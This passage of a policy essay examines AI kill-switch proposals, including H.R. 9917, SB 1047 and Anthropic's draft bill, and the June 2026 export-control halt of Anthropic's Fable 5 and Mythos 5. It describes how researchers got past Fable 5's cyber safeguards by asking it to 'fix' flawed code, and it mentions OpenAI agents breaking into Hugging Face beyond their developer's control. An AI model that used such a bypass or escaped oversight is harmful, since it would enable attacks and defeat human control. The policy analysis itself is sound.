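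H.R. 9917 goes beyond catastrophe more clearly in its treatment of individual users, because a company would have to be able to suspend people who might only break its "terms of service". Companies write their own terms, which may forbid things that endanger nobody, such as sharing a password. The department could also give a company a user's name without grounds for an order, since nothing in the bill forbids it. A company that wanted a good relationship with the department might then suspend the user voluntarily. The bill lets only the company appeal an order, so it would give the user no way to challenge either an ordered or a voluntary suspension.

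Supporters can rightly reply that companies already suspend users who break their terms, and that an emergency order can be narrow only if a company can suspend accounts one at a time. But neither point requires the clause to mention "terms of service". In the release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation says the government would have the power to act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". If that is the purpose, Congress could limit the clause to users who pose a risk of a covered incident without removing any power the government needs in an emergency.

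### Attackers

O'Grady's main objection is that a mandatory kill switch is a backdoor, a vulnerability that engineers create on purpose and then have to defend. O'Grady compares it to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip the following year. O'Grady concedes that the analogy has limits, because the Clipper Chip put the secrecy of messages at risk, while the risk with a kill switch would be to the availability of a service. But availability matters a great deal if banks, power grids and water systems come to depend on AI agents.

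*An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) makes a similar argument. The International Center for Law & Economics, a free-market think tank, lists the piece as an affiliate's work. The article describes an imagined AI system that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out the people trying to stop it. The writers call this scenario science fiction. They argue that a kill switch would not solve the problem and would create new dangers for infrastructure. They prefer rigorous testing, security by design and resilience.

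"Backdoor" is a poor description of H.R. 9917, because the bill would not give the government or anyone else outside the company access to the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers already has staff who can turn it off, and an attacker who stole their passwords could do so today. The company could reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve a shutdown and keeping the controls on a separate network. It could also practise restoring service, which would limit the damage from a malicious shutdown.

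Even so, the new controls could help attackers. A criminal who could suspend a single account might disable one bank's fraud checks without causing a worldwide outage that everyone would notice. An attacker might also forge a government order, since a company facing heavy daily fines would have reason to comply before checking. H.R. 9917 does not require companies to protect their shutdown controls or the department to send orders securely. Congress could add both requirements without weakening the duty.

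The danger would be greater if the switch were in the hardware, because a flaw in a widely used chip could affect many developers at once, while a flaw in one company's controls would mainly affect that company's customers. Slashdot reports that the researchers who proposed chip licensing warned of its risks, and that a badly built switch could become a target for cybercriminals.

O'Grady prefers mandatory red-teaming (testing in which experts try to make a system fail), stronger security requirements and clear liability rules. These measures would make an emergency less likely, but they would not stop a model that had already begun to cause harm. Congress could require them as well as a shutdown capability.

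### Foreign customers

A foreign government might also hesitate to run its services on American AI if the law required a remote kill switch. O'Grady argues that H.R. 9917 would reinforce European fears that the US government could shut down American technology at will, and notes that Europe is already developing alternatives. American companies could therefore lose customers even if nobody ever used the switch.

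Supporters can reply that the government has already shown it can cut off foreign users through export law, if only "awkwardly", in Lieu and Moran's word as reported in PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. A foreign customer might rather deal with a law that has defined triggers and a right of appeal than with a government that improvises.

H.R. 9917 offers little of that reassurance, however. A foreign customer would still be exposed to export controls and would have no right to appeal a shutdown order. Bhargava says some companies are asking for kill-switch-like controls in their contracts with AI vendors, but those customers want to stop a system themselves. A bank in Frankfurt could want its own switch and still distrust one that the U.S. government could order its vendor to use.

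### What the duty adds to controls that already exist

Companies can already switch off the models they run, and some are developing better controls without being legally required to. The News International reports that Sam Altman has said OpenAI is working on automatic shut-off systems. Critics can therefore argue that a mandate would add only official control. Bhargava also distinguishes building the controls from using them, and says that their use under the bill is "a government decision, not a private-entity decision".

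However, companies will not necessarily build everything the public needs. Bhargava also says that the controls are costly and that existing technology does not always have them. Customers may pay to be able to stop an agent that is damaging their own business, but they have less reason to pay to protect strangers it might harm. Those strangers cannot negotiate a contract with the developer, so a legal duty is one of the few ways to protect them.

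ControlAI adds that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system may need hours, days or longer to reach the right people and persuade them to shut it down. A shutdown capability would save time only after they agreed, and H.R. 9917 contains no procedure for warning another company about such a problem.

NetChoice, a technology trade association, objected in *Flicking the Kill Switch on California’s AI Leadership* that SB 1047 relied on "hypothetical scenarios and underdeveloped standards". The complaint about hypothetical scenarios has become harder to defend since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the one about standards still has some force. O'Grady wrote in August 2026 that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation had not finished its security standards for agents, so companies might have to build shutdown controls before anyone had agreed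 on how to secure them.

The critics' first objection is also weaker if companies can already halt a whole model, because a duty to maintain that ability would then do little to make a broad halt easier. The duty in H.R. 9917 would mainly add narrower controls, which could lead to more orders but would give officials an alternative to a full shutdown. The power to issue orders, combined with loose conditions for using it, would do much more than the duty to make a broad halt easier. Most of the objections about punishment, pressure on users and foreign distrust concern that power, and they apply far less to a law like SB 1047.

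## The case for requiring the capability but restricting who may order its use

If the danger lies mainly in the power to order a shutdown, Congress could require developers to build the capability and put strict legal conditions on compelling its use. People who hold this third view accept that nobody can build good controls during an emergency, and that an official who can easily halt models will sometimes use that power badly.

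Anthropic has argued for a restricted power of this kind. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* introduced a framework, dated June 2026, that would give governments "the legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments". According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to limit that authority to four kinds of risk and protect it against political favouritism. Perez reports that, after the government's directive of 12 June, the company said the process should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

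Perez's study of past incidents suggests why capability and authority need separate treatment. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents from a public database by whether anybody stopped the AI system and, if not, what was missing. Nobody stopped it in 972 of them. In 340 of those cases, somebody had a means of stopping the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but either legal authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases) was lacking. For agents, however, technology was lacking in 30 of 35 cases.

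On these figures, a duty to build would help most with agents and a power to issue orders most with simpler systems. The evidence on agents is thin, because only six of the 30 cases involved software agents and most of the rest involved vehicles or robots. The number of legal gaps also depends on Perez's decision to count harm from AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, as a legal problem.

### Four ways to divide the power

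SB 1047 would have left the shutdown decision to the developer, although the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction. H.R. 9917 would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an order first and leave the company to challenge it afterwards.

Anthropic's own draft bill would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court to block a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026, after Anthropic had pitched it to members of Congress, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who test the company's models, according to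 Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

Perez's proposal would require developers and others to maintain the capacity to stop an agent at each point where somebody can halt it. Public authorities could also order emergency halts of the infrastructure that AI runs on, which neither bill nor Anthropic's draft expressly provides for. But each order would have to give reasons, expire soon and set conditions for resuming.

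| Model | Who can compel a halt | What must exist first | How the halt ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | A court, if the Attorney General sues | A violation of the bill | The court lifts its injunction |
| H.R. 9917 | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident | The bill has no terms for this |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, if Commerce petitions | An imminent catastrophic risk | The court lifts its order |
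| Perez's proposal | A public authority | Evidence open to supervisors and independent evaluators | The order expires, or the developer meets its conditions |

The draft would also override some state AI laws. After critics attacked it, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would make it clearer that states keep a role in "regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model" (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). A state could then carry out one part of the third view by requiring the capability, while a federal court carried out the other by deciding whether to compel its use.

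### The trigger and the standard of proof

Under Anthropic's draft, the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Amodei's fourth category, automated AI research, is not a ground for blocking a model.

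Cimino defended the thresholds as taken from California law. But California's definition, as Anthropic (2026) summarised it in the June framework, refers to a "foreseeable and material risk", and a risk can be material for years without being imminent. Legislators also wrote that definition for laws about planning and reporting, where a high threshold mostly reduces companies' paperwork. In a law about halting models, a high threshold can keep the government from acting until it is nearly too late. Cimino conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the thresholds.

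The draft would probably have ruled out the June halt. Commerce would have had to show that a way around one model's safeguards was about to cause mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic argued that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models could do the same. Ruling out the halt may be the right result, but Anthropic, which the government had just halted, had an obvious interest in it. The draft might also have ruled out an order after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents had escaped their developer's control, but Commerce would still have had to show that a catastrophe was imminent.

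H.R. 9917 has nearly the opposite fault, because the Secretary would have to wait for an incident, but even a trivial one might be enough. Each text also relies on a single trigger, which can't suit every measure. Weak evidence may justify suspending a few accounts for two days, but stopping a model worldwide for a month should require much stronger evidence.

The standard of proof is separate from the size of the risk. If a judge is nearly certain that a model has a 5 percent chance of helping somebody kill thousands of people, the government has proved a risk, and the law only has to specify whether 5 percent is enough. If the judge instead thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the government's evidence is right, and that the deaths are certain if it is, the expected harm is the same, but the government has proved almost nothing. A statute that asks for proof of "risk" should state both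 how likely the harm must be and how sure the judge must be of the facts. H.R. 9917 states neither, because it only requires the Secretary to "determine" that an incident has occurred.

Anthropic's draft would also require the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected, Hashim reports, that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running. A judge who had already found that a catastrophe was imminent would almost certainly consider that harm anyway. Still, the wording favours the company, and Congress could correct it by telling the court to weigh both harms.

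A demanding standard also protects a company that holds all the evidence. Under the draft, evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours, but the company could pay them and they could certify themselves. Mowshowitz worries that an evaluator chosen by the company would probably be the government's only source of information from inside it. H.R. 9917, the bill before the U.S. Congress, handles this better by letting the department subpoena documents and testimony. Perez would give both supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right of access. Without some right to the evidence, a government that had to prove its case could lose simply because it had not seen the test results.

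### Whether a judge should act before or after the halt

The Hugging Face breach suggests a weakness in the obvious objection to prior court approval, which is that an AI incident may be over before a judge has read the papers. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only four days later, according to Perez. During the attack, the government could not have known which company to order to stop, even if it had not needed a judge's approval.

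In a very fast incident, the first halt will usually have to come from the developer or the target. A compelled halt matters most when the developer knows about the alarm and disagrees with it, or is slow to act. Officials may then have only hours, but a judge can act in that time.

Cimino compared the court's role in the draft to its role in urgent workplace-safety cases. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the Secretary of Labor can ask a federal district court to restrain an imminent danger. Mowshowitz points out that the court can do so without first notifying the employer. Such an order lasts at most five days, so the employer soon gets a hearing. Officials therefore need a judge's agreement, but the judge can act before the company argues its case.

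Mowshowitz thinks even this is the wrong comparison for frontier AI, because a mistake could be permanent. He wants the government to take the model down first and argue later, under a formal procedure that the company could quickly challenge. He also takes the potential for abuse seriously, especially through threats.

A law could combine these positions by letting the department halt a model on its own authority for, say, 72 hours and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer. California has a roughly similar rule for interrupting phone service, which normally requires court approval first but makes an exception for extreme emergencies. A company that earned $500 million a year from a model would lose about $4 million in revenue during a 72-hour halt, along with any customers who left.

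A time limit on a shutdown order offers little protection if officials can issue another order when the first expires. The law would have to forbid a second order based on the same facts. Otherwise, officials could keep renewing a 72-hour order for a month without a judge ever seeing the evidence.

### Reasons, expiry and restarting

The government has not published the June directive or stated its legal basis, according to Perez. In a post quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, both critics of heavy AI regulation, argued that "arbitrary, unexplained" use of export controls would make companies slow to release new models. A company that does not know why the government halted one model cannot tell whether the next one is safe to release.

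Written reasons also make court review more useful. American courts generally judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time, so an official who has to write them down cannot easily switch to better ones later. H.R. 9917 would require a report to Congress but no written reasons for the company. Officials could put sensitive evidence in a sealed annex for the judge and publish the rest.

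An expiry date makes officials responsible for keeping a halt going. Without one, a model can stay offline just because nobody in the department has reviewed the order. The FRONTIER Act has the clearest expiry terms among the American bills, but its renewal process is weak because the Secretary of Commerce could make much the same finding every 90 days. Requiring a judge to approve each renewal, on stronger evidence each time, would be a better safeguard, since officials should know more about a real danger after three months than they did on the first day.

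Conditions for resuming service protect a company that has repaired the fault. Perez notes that Anthropic's models came back in stages, based on evidence of a fix. A shutdown order should name the fault and the test that would show it was fixed. But an official could set a test that nobody can pass, such as proof that no user will ever misuse the model, so a judge should be able to strike out conditions unrelated to the original danger.

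H.R. 9917 provides no compensation for a mistaken shutdown order. Paying compensation from the department's own budget would make officials bear some of the cost they impose.

### What the Constitution requires

Much of this protection would have to come from Congress, because the Constitution requires less than supporters of the third view want. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a hearing beforehand, but in an emergency the hearing can come later. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors shut down dangerous mines immediately. Under the law, the Secretary of the Interior had to answer a mine operator's request for relief within five days, and a shutdown order lapsed after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing.

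H.R. 9917 has a similar five-day deadline but no equivalent of the 30-day limit. A court might still find the bill adequate, because the company could go straight to the appeals court.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, looked for restrictions on dangerous AI that would survive in American courts. They thought requiring government approval before a model's release would raise negligible due process problems, provided that regulators define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company whose model is already on sale has a stronger due process claim than one waiting for approval, because it has customers and revenue to lose. That claim would probably get it a faster hearing, but not necessarily one before its model is halted.

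The free speech question is less settled. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people create with it, but not the weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about export licences for encryption software, which they note is not binding. On their reading, the appeals court did not treat code that only instructs a machine as speech, and weights resemble such code. If they are right, users who lose a tool for writing may have a better speech claim than the developer that loses a product.

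Much would also depend on the reason for the halt. A fire inspector can close a newspaper's offices if the building is unsafe, even though that stops the presses. An order to halt an agent that is breaking into computers is similar, because it is aimed at what the agent does. An order to halt a chatbot because officials dislike its answers would be aimed at speech and would be very hard for the government to defend. In an analysis of AI regulation and free speech, the Cato Institute noted that the government had given no public explanation for the June shutdown. Without one, the public cannot tell which kind of order it was.

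A narrow halt can raise a harder free-speech question than a full shutdown, which affects every topic equally. H.R. 9917 would also let the department order a company to suspend a "use pattern", and officials could define the pattern by subject, such as all questions about a particular virus. Such an order would affect far fewer people than a full shutdown, but it would restrict what they could ask about. Courts are most sceptical of restrictions based on content, so a law that favours narrow halts should specify that officials may target conduct or a dangerous capability, but not an opinion.

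The Constitution also affects who can create the power. Mark and Scher argue that agencies would need new legislation from Congress to regulate AI releases, partly because courts expect clear authority for decisions of major importance. The June directive relied on what Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls an "unprecedented use of export control laws", and so invited a challenge to its legal authority. A statute with strict conditions would remove that weakness. It would restrain officials who met resistance in court, but it would also make any order that satisfied the conditions much easier to defend legally than the June directive.

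### Which conditions work against bad faith

Several safeguards in H.R. 9917, such as consultation with other officials and the petition for reconsideration, depend on the good faith of the official they are supposed to restrain. Written reasons alone are not much better, since a dishonest official can write plausible ones. Automatic expiry and a requirement to persuade a judge both work without the official's cooperation.

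The judge must be willing to question the official explanation. Courts can act within weeks, even against the military. On 26 March, for example, Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in its dispute with the Pentagon over the supply-chain-risk label, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*.

But courts often defer to the government's judgement about security. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned the video app in the United States unless its Chinese parent company sold it, and gave substantial weight to the government's predictions about the danger. An official with a bad motive and classified evidence of a cyber threat might fare better in court than the Pentagon did. The instruction in Anthropic's draft to decide "without deference" is useful here, although it would also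 apply when officials were honest and knew more than the judge.

These conditions would do little if officials could go around them. Stanciuc reports that the draft would bar every other agency and official from suspending a model, but Cimino said it "doesn't replace" export controls or other national security powers. If Cimino is right, officials who could not show an imminent catastrophe could repeat what they did in June. But if the draft does bar all other suspensions, as Stanciuc reports, the government might be unable to respond to a danger that nobody thought to list. Congress could avoid both results by applying the same rules on reasons, expiry and court approval to any federal order that halts a model, whichever law authorizes it.

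Limits on who may order a shutdown would not cover requests, because a judge has no order to review when a company gives in to a request. In June, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request, and Perez attributes the government's leverage to voluntary agreements. If lawful orders became harder to obtain, officials might make more such requests, and companies that wanted government contracts would have reason to agree.

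Having the company carry out the order does little to prevent a halt, but it makes a secret one harder. Anthropic disputed the June directive and obeyed it anyway, and the daily fines in H.R. 9917 would discourage most companies from refusing. The directive was unpublished, so Perez had to describe it from Anthropic's statement and press reports. Because H.R. 9917 would have the company notify its users, an official could not easily halt a widely used model in secret. A government could do so more easily if it had its own switch or could forbid the company to speak.

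## The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

No government has yet ordered a shutdown under a law like H.R. 9917. The closest test of the dispute is the improvised halt of 12 June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from every customer to comply with an export-control order aimed at foreign nationals.

### The models and the report that alarmed officials

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. Both used the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations, for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the public and had classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers) to block dangerous hacking work. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly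 past them would probably still not get anything dangerous.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes a detailed public description by Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. They then turned its output, through several manual steps, into scripts that tested the repairs. The worry was that an attacker could compare the repaired code with the original, find the flaw, and exploit it wherever nobody had yet fixed it.

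According to Fortune (2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. Other accounts of Jassy's part differ. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, S&P Global (2026) reported. Kessler said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does that kind of assessment. Anthropic says researchers from the same centre tested both the original safeguards and their replacements and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Even strong safeguards may be inadequate for a very dangerous model, but the government has not explained why these were inadequate.

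### Nine hours on 12 June

*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that officials spent hours on the morning of Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. Some later accounts say Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the export-control order. In Axios' timeline, the 90 minutes applied to an earlier demand, and Anthropic let that deadline pass.

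The written order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model anywhere or giving any "foreign person" access to it, including foreign staff in the company's own offices. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the written order and about nine hours after the 1 p.m. call.

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, which helps explain why an order limited to foreigners led to a worldwide halt. But the government had asked for a complete takedown that afternoon, before it sent the order. The Wall Street Journal, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that evening, "This means we can't have the model out," and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If the report is accurate, Lutnick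 intended the worldwide halt, and the nationality rule was a legal means of getting it.

### Three reasons for one halt

Officials gave several reasons for the halt, and each implies a different condition for ending it. Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. That risk might never go away. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model, as Rozenshtein recounts. On that account, a repair should have ended the halt. Anthropic could do little to meet a third condition, which an unnamed official gave Axios' *Scoop* (2026): the model had to stay locked down until the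 government had hardened its own security, perhaps within weeks.

Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases by the leading developers. In later tests of a case where Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, the company found that every other model it tried could do the same, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5.

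Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but Moussouris reached a similar one, telling Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research. The government's best reply is that a bypass that exposes something trivial now may expose something serious later. Mowshowitz proposed testing this on real software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos could exploit but weaker models could not, to see whether somebody using Amazon's technique on Fable 5 could exploit it. A successful exploit would have supported the government's case far better than the original demonstration did.

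Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block models, provided a statute set out a fair and transparent process. Days earlier, Amodei had argued in an essay that such a power should be based on third-party assessments. When the restrictions ended, the company added that the rules should apply equally to all leading developers.

The June process failed most of these tests. The government addressed the order to one company, published no outside assessment, and reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Officials told Axios that no other model had passed the bar Mythos set. They also complained about Anthropic's conduct. One source familiar with the government's thinking said that if the company had fixed the problem or paused access, "this would have never happened". An Anthropic source replied that the company had notified the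 government several times before the release and heard no objection.

### A law written for something else

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company without public rulemaking. Rozenshtein, a law professor, wrote three days later that the legal basis was "facially plausible" but depended on what the government was trying to control. Export law most clearly covers model weights, but a user who sends a question to Fable 5 never receives the weights. A control on the weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the fault. The law might also cover dangerous answers, if they counted as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein thought it was far from clear whether remote use of a model is itself an export.

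Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, the day after Rozenshtein's article appeared, and its text made the case look weaker. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick targeted the models themselves, not just dangerous answers. One of the two provisions he cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, yet the order covered foreigners everywhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also cites three advisory opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, in which the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. The House had also passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already covered it.

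No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Mowshowitz thought Anthropic would probably win in court, but that suing might end any chance of a negotiated settlement. Anthropic obeyed without waiting for a ruling, so the doubtful legal basis did not delay the halt, though it may have helped to end it.

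Perez still described the directive as unpublished in October, although Bloomberg had printed the text. The evidence behind it remains unpublished. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of Congress from both parties, including Ted Lieu, asked the department on 18 June for the factual basis, the technical evaluations, the criteria for lifting the restriction and the name of whoever would decide. Kessler's testimony a month later covered little of this, but Kessler did say that no other department had formally reviewed the directive and that none had to. H.R. 9917 would at least require the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult two other officials first.

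### How the models came back

| Date | What changed | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Lutnick exempted approved users of Mythos 5 | Certain US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, their foreign staff, and Anthropic's own foreign staff |
| 30 June | Lutnick lifted the controls on both models | Anthropic, which could now restore service |
| 1 July | Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 | Users worldwide on its own products, with access through cloud companies to follow |

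Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, returned first because the government trusted the people using it. Anthropic already restricted it to approved organisations but could not separate foreigners from Americans within them. Lutnick's exemption removed that problem by covering the organisations' foreign employees, which required a change of wording but no new technology. The same exemption on 12 June would have let the organisations keep using the model, which suggests that a narrower halt was possible even though Anthropic could not check users' nationality.

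The concession was also precarious, because Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Britain sought an exemption for its citizens and companies and was refused, according to a post that Mowshowitz quotes.

Fable 5 did need a technical change. Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so customers got back a slightly less useful product. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, prompt warnings about serious bypasses and computing power for research. It described these as a mix of existing work and new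 proposals. It is unclear whether the government made any of them a condition of lifting the controls.

### How broad and how costly the halt was

Whether the halt was too broad depends on the danger it was meant to address. If the danger was foreign military intelligence, the order was far too broad because it barred every foreign national, and Anthropic's withdrawal then cut off every American as well. Axios notes that the company was already blocking foreign adversaries on its own. If the danger was Amazon's technique, nearly all the use that the halt stopped was unrelated to it, and the new classifier was the narrow remedy. If the danger was a model too capable for the government's defences, a complete withdrawal made more sense, though it is then hard to see why Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5.

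Nobody has published a count of the users affected. Anthropic referred to a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure does not show how many had used Fable 5 in its three days on the market, or how many of those users were American. Customers kept access to Anthropic's other models, so most could presumably return to whatever they had used the week before.

There is no total for the losses either. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* reports Legion's claim that every day of the order disrupted its product and operations, but the case ended before a court tested the claim. The organisations using Mythos 5 lost at least two weeks of searching for weaknesses in their own systems, which could be harmful if attackers found any first. Some were still waiting for access on 30 June. Anthropic warned in its prospectus for selling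 shares to the public that similar actions could do "significant reputational harm", as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports, but it did not put a figure on the June suspension.

Some of the damage may last longer than the outage. Alex Stamos, who organised an open letter against the restrictions, said in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz that companies were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States. Fortune (2026) found many more American businesses discussing open-weight models, which no supplier can take away. Halting models this way may therefore push customers towards models that the government cannot shut down.

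The halt was technically easy to reverse. It is impossible to say whether the losses it caused were small compared with the expected harm, because neither the losses nor the government's evidence has been disclosed.

### The case for preparation

Supporters of a built-in capability can argue that Anthropic lacked a precise way to carry out a limited order. If it had been able to separate users by nationality, it could have kept serving Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig drew a similar lesson in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advising companies to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality.

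Lutnick's reported remark weakens this argument considerably. If the department wanted the models withdrawn, a working nationality filter would have thwarted it, and officials might have used another power. A reliable filter would also have required Anthropic to demand proof of citizenship from every user, every day, in case a government someday issued an order like this one. An account suspension does not impose that burden on people who have done nothing wrong.

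The dispute over the bypass itself is a better argument for preparation. Anthropic already had a filter that sent suspicious requests to a weaker model, so it might have widened the filter temporarily on 12 June while engineers studied Amazon's report. That would have annoyed programmers but kept the model online. But the two sides had no agreed way to decide how serious the bypass was and what response it deserved. Anthropic has since begun drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily somebody could turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to discover. Anthropic has also promised to begin preliminary countermeasures immediately in the most serious cases. A shared scale would make overreaction harder to justify, although it would not restrain an official acting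 in bad faith.

### The case for the critics

Critics can point to how easily the government got the models withdrawn. Anthropic refused the first demand and held out for about four hours. Once the letter came, the company's ability to switch off its own models let officials have them withdrawn worldwide before midnight. They did so under a statute written for exports, with no judge and no formal review by other departments. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". One person familiar with the matter told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House".

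But Anthropic could already shut the models down without a law requiring that capability, so rejecting SB 1047 or H.R. 9917 would not have prevented the June halt. The critics' argument is strongest as a warning about how officials act when they can assume a developer has this capability. In this case, they first asked for the broadest restriction, then accepted a narrower one two weeks later.

Even that warning rests on one administration and one company, which were already fighting in court. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributes the halt partly to personality clashes, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it. Officials might have treated a company they liked more gently, or got the same result with a private call instead of an order, as they did when OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 that month. The episode also involved a model that was still under human control. Anthropic could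 take Fable 5 offline because it was on the company's servers and did not resist. The model had been in use for only three days, so its withdrawal did not test whether hospitals or power companies could manage without a system they relied on.

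## Whether earlier mandated controls spread beyond their purpose

The withdrawal of Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, which is too short to show whether officials gradually find new uses for a control once companies have built it. Controls on phone and internet networks have a much longer history. They can spread when more companies have to build them or when officials use them for new purposes, and outsiders can also break into them.

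### The wiretap law of 1994

The closest American precedent is the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, or CALEA, which requires telephone companies to design their networks so that the government can tap them. Companies already had to help with wiretaps before CALEA. According to the House Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994), a phone company refused to help the FBI with an authorised tap soon after the 1968 wiretap law passed. An appeals court sided with the company in 1970, and two months later Congress let judges order companies to assist. But no court had decided whether a company also had to design its network so that a tap would work.

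By the 1990s, new technology was interfering with police surveillance. The FBI gave Congress details of 183 cases in which police had run into technical problems. In 54, the problem was the limited capacity of mobile networks to handle taps. In at least eight, the company could not separate the target's communications from those of other customers.

CALEA therefore requires a carrier to be able to isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them "to the exclusion of any other communications" (U.S. Code, *Assistance capability requirements*). This supports the argument that controls built early can keep government action narrow. Without this capability, police might have to tap a line that many people share. The committee saw this risk with office switchboards, which it left out of the bill, and urged courts to examine requests to tap shared lines "very carefully".

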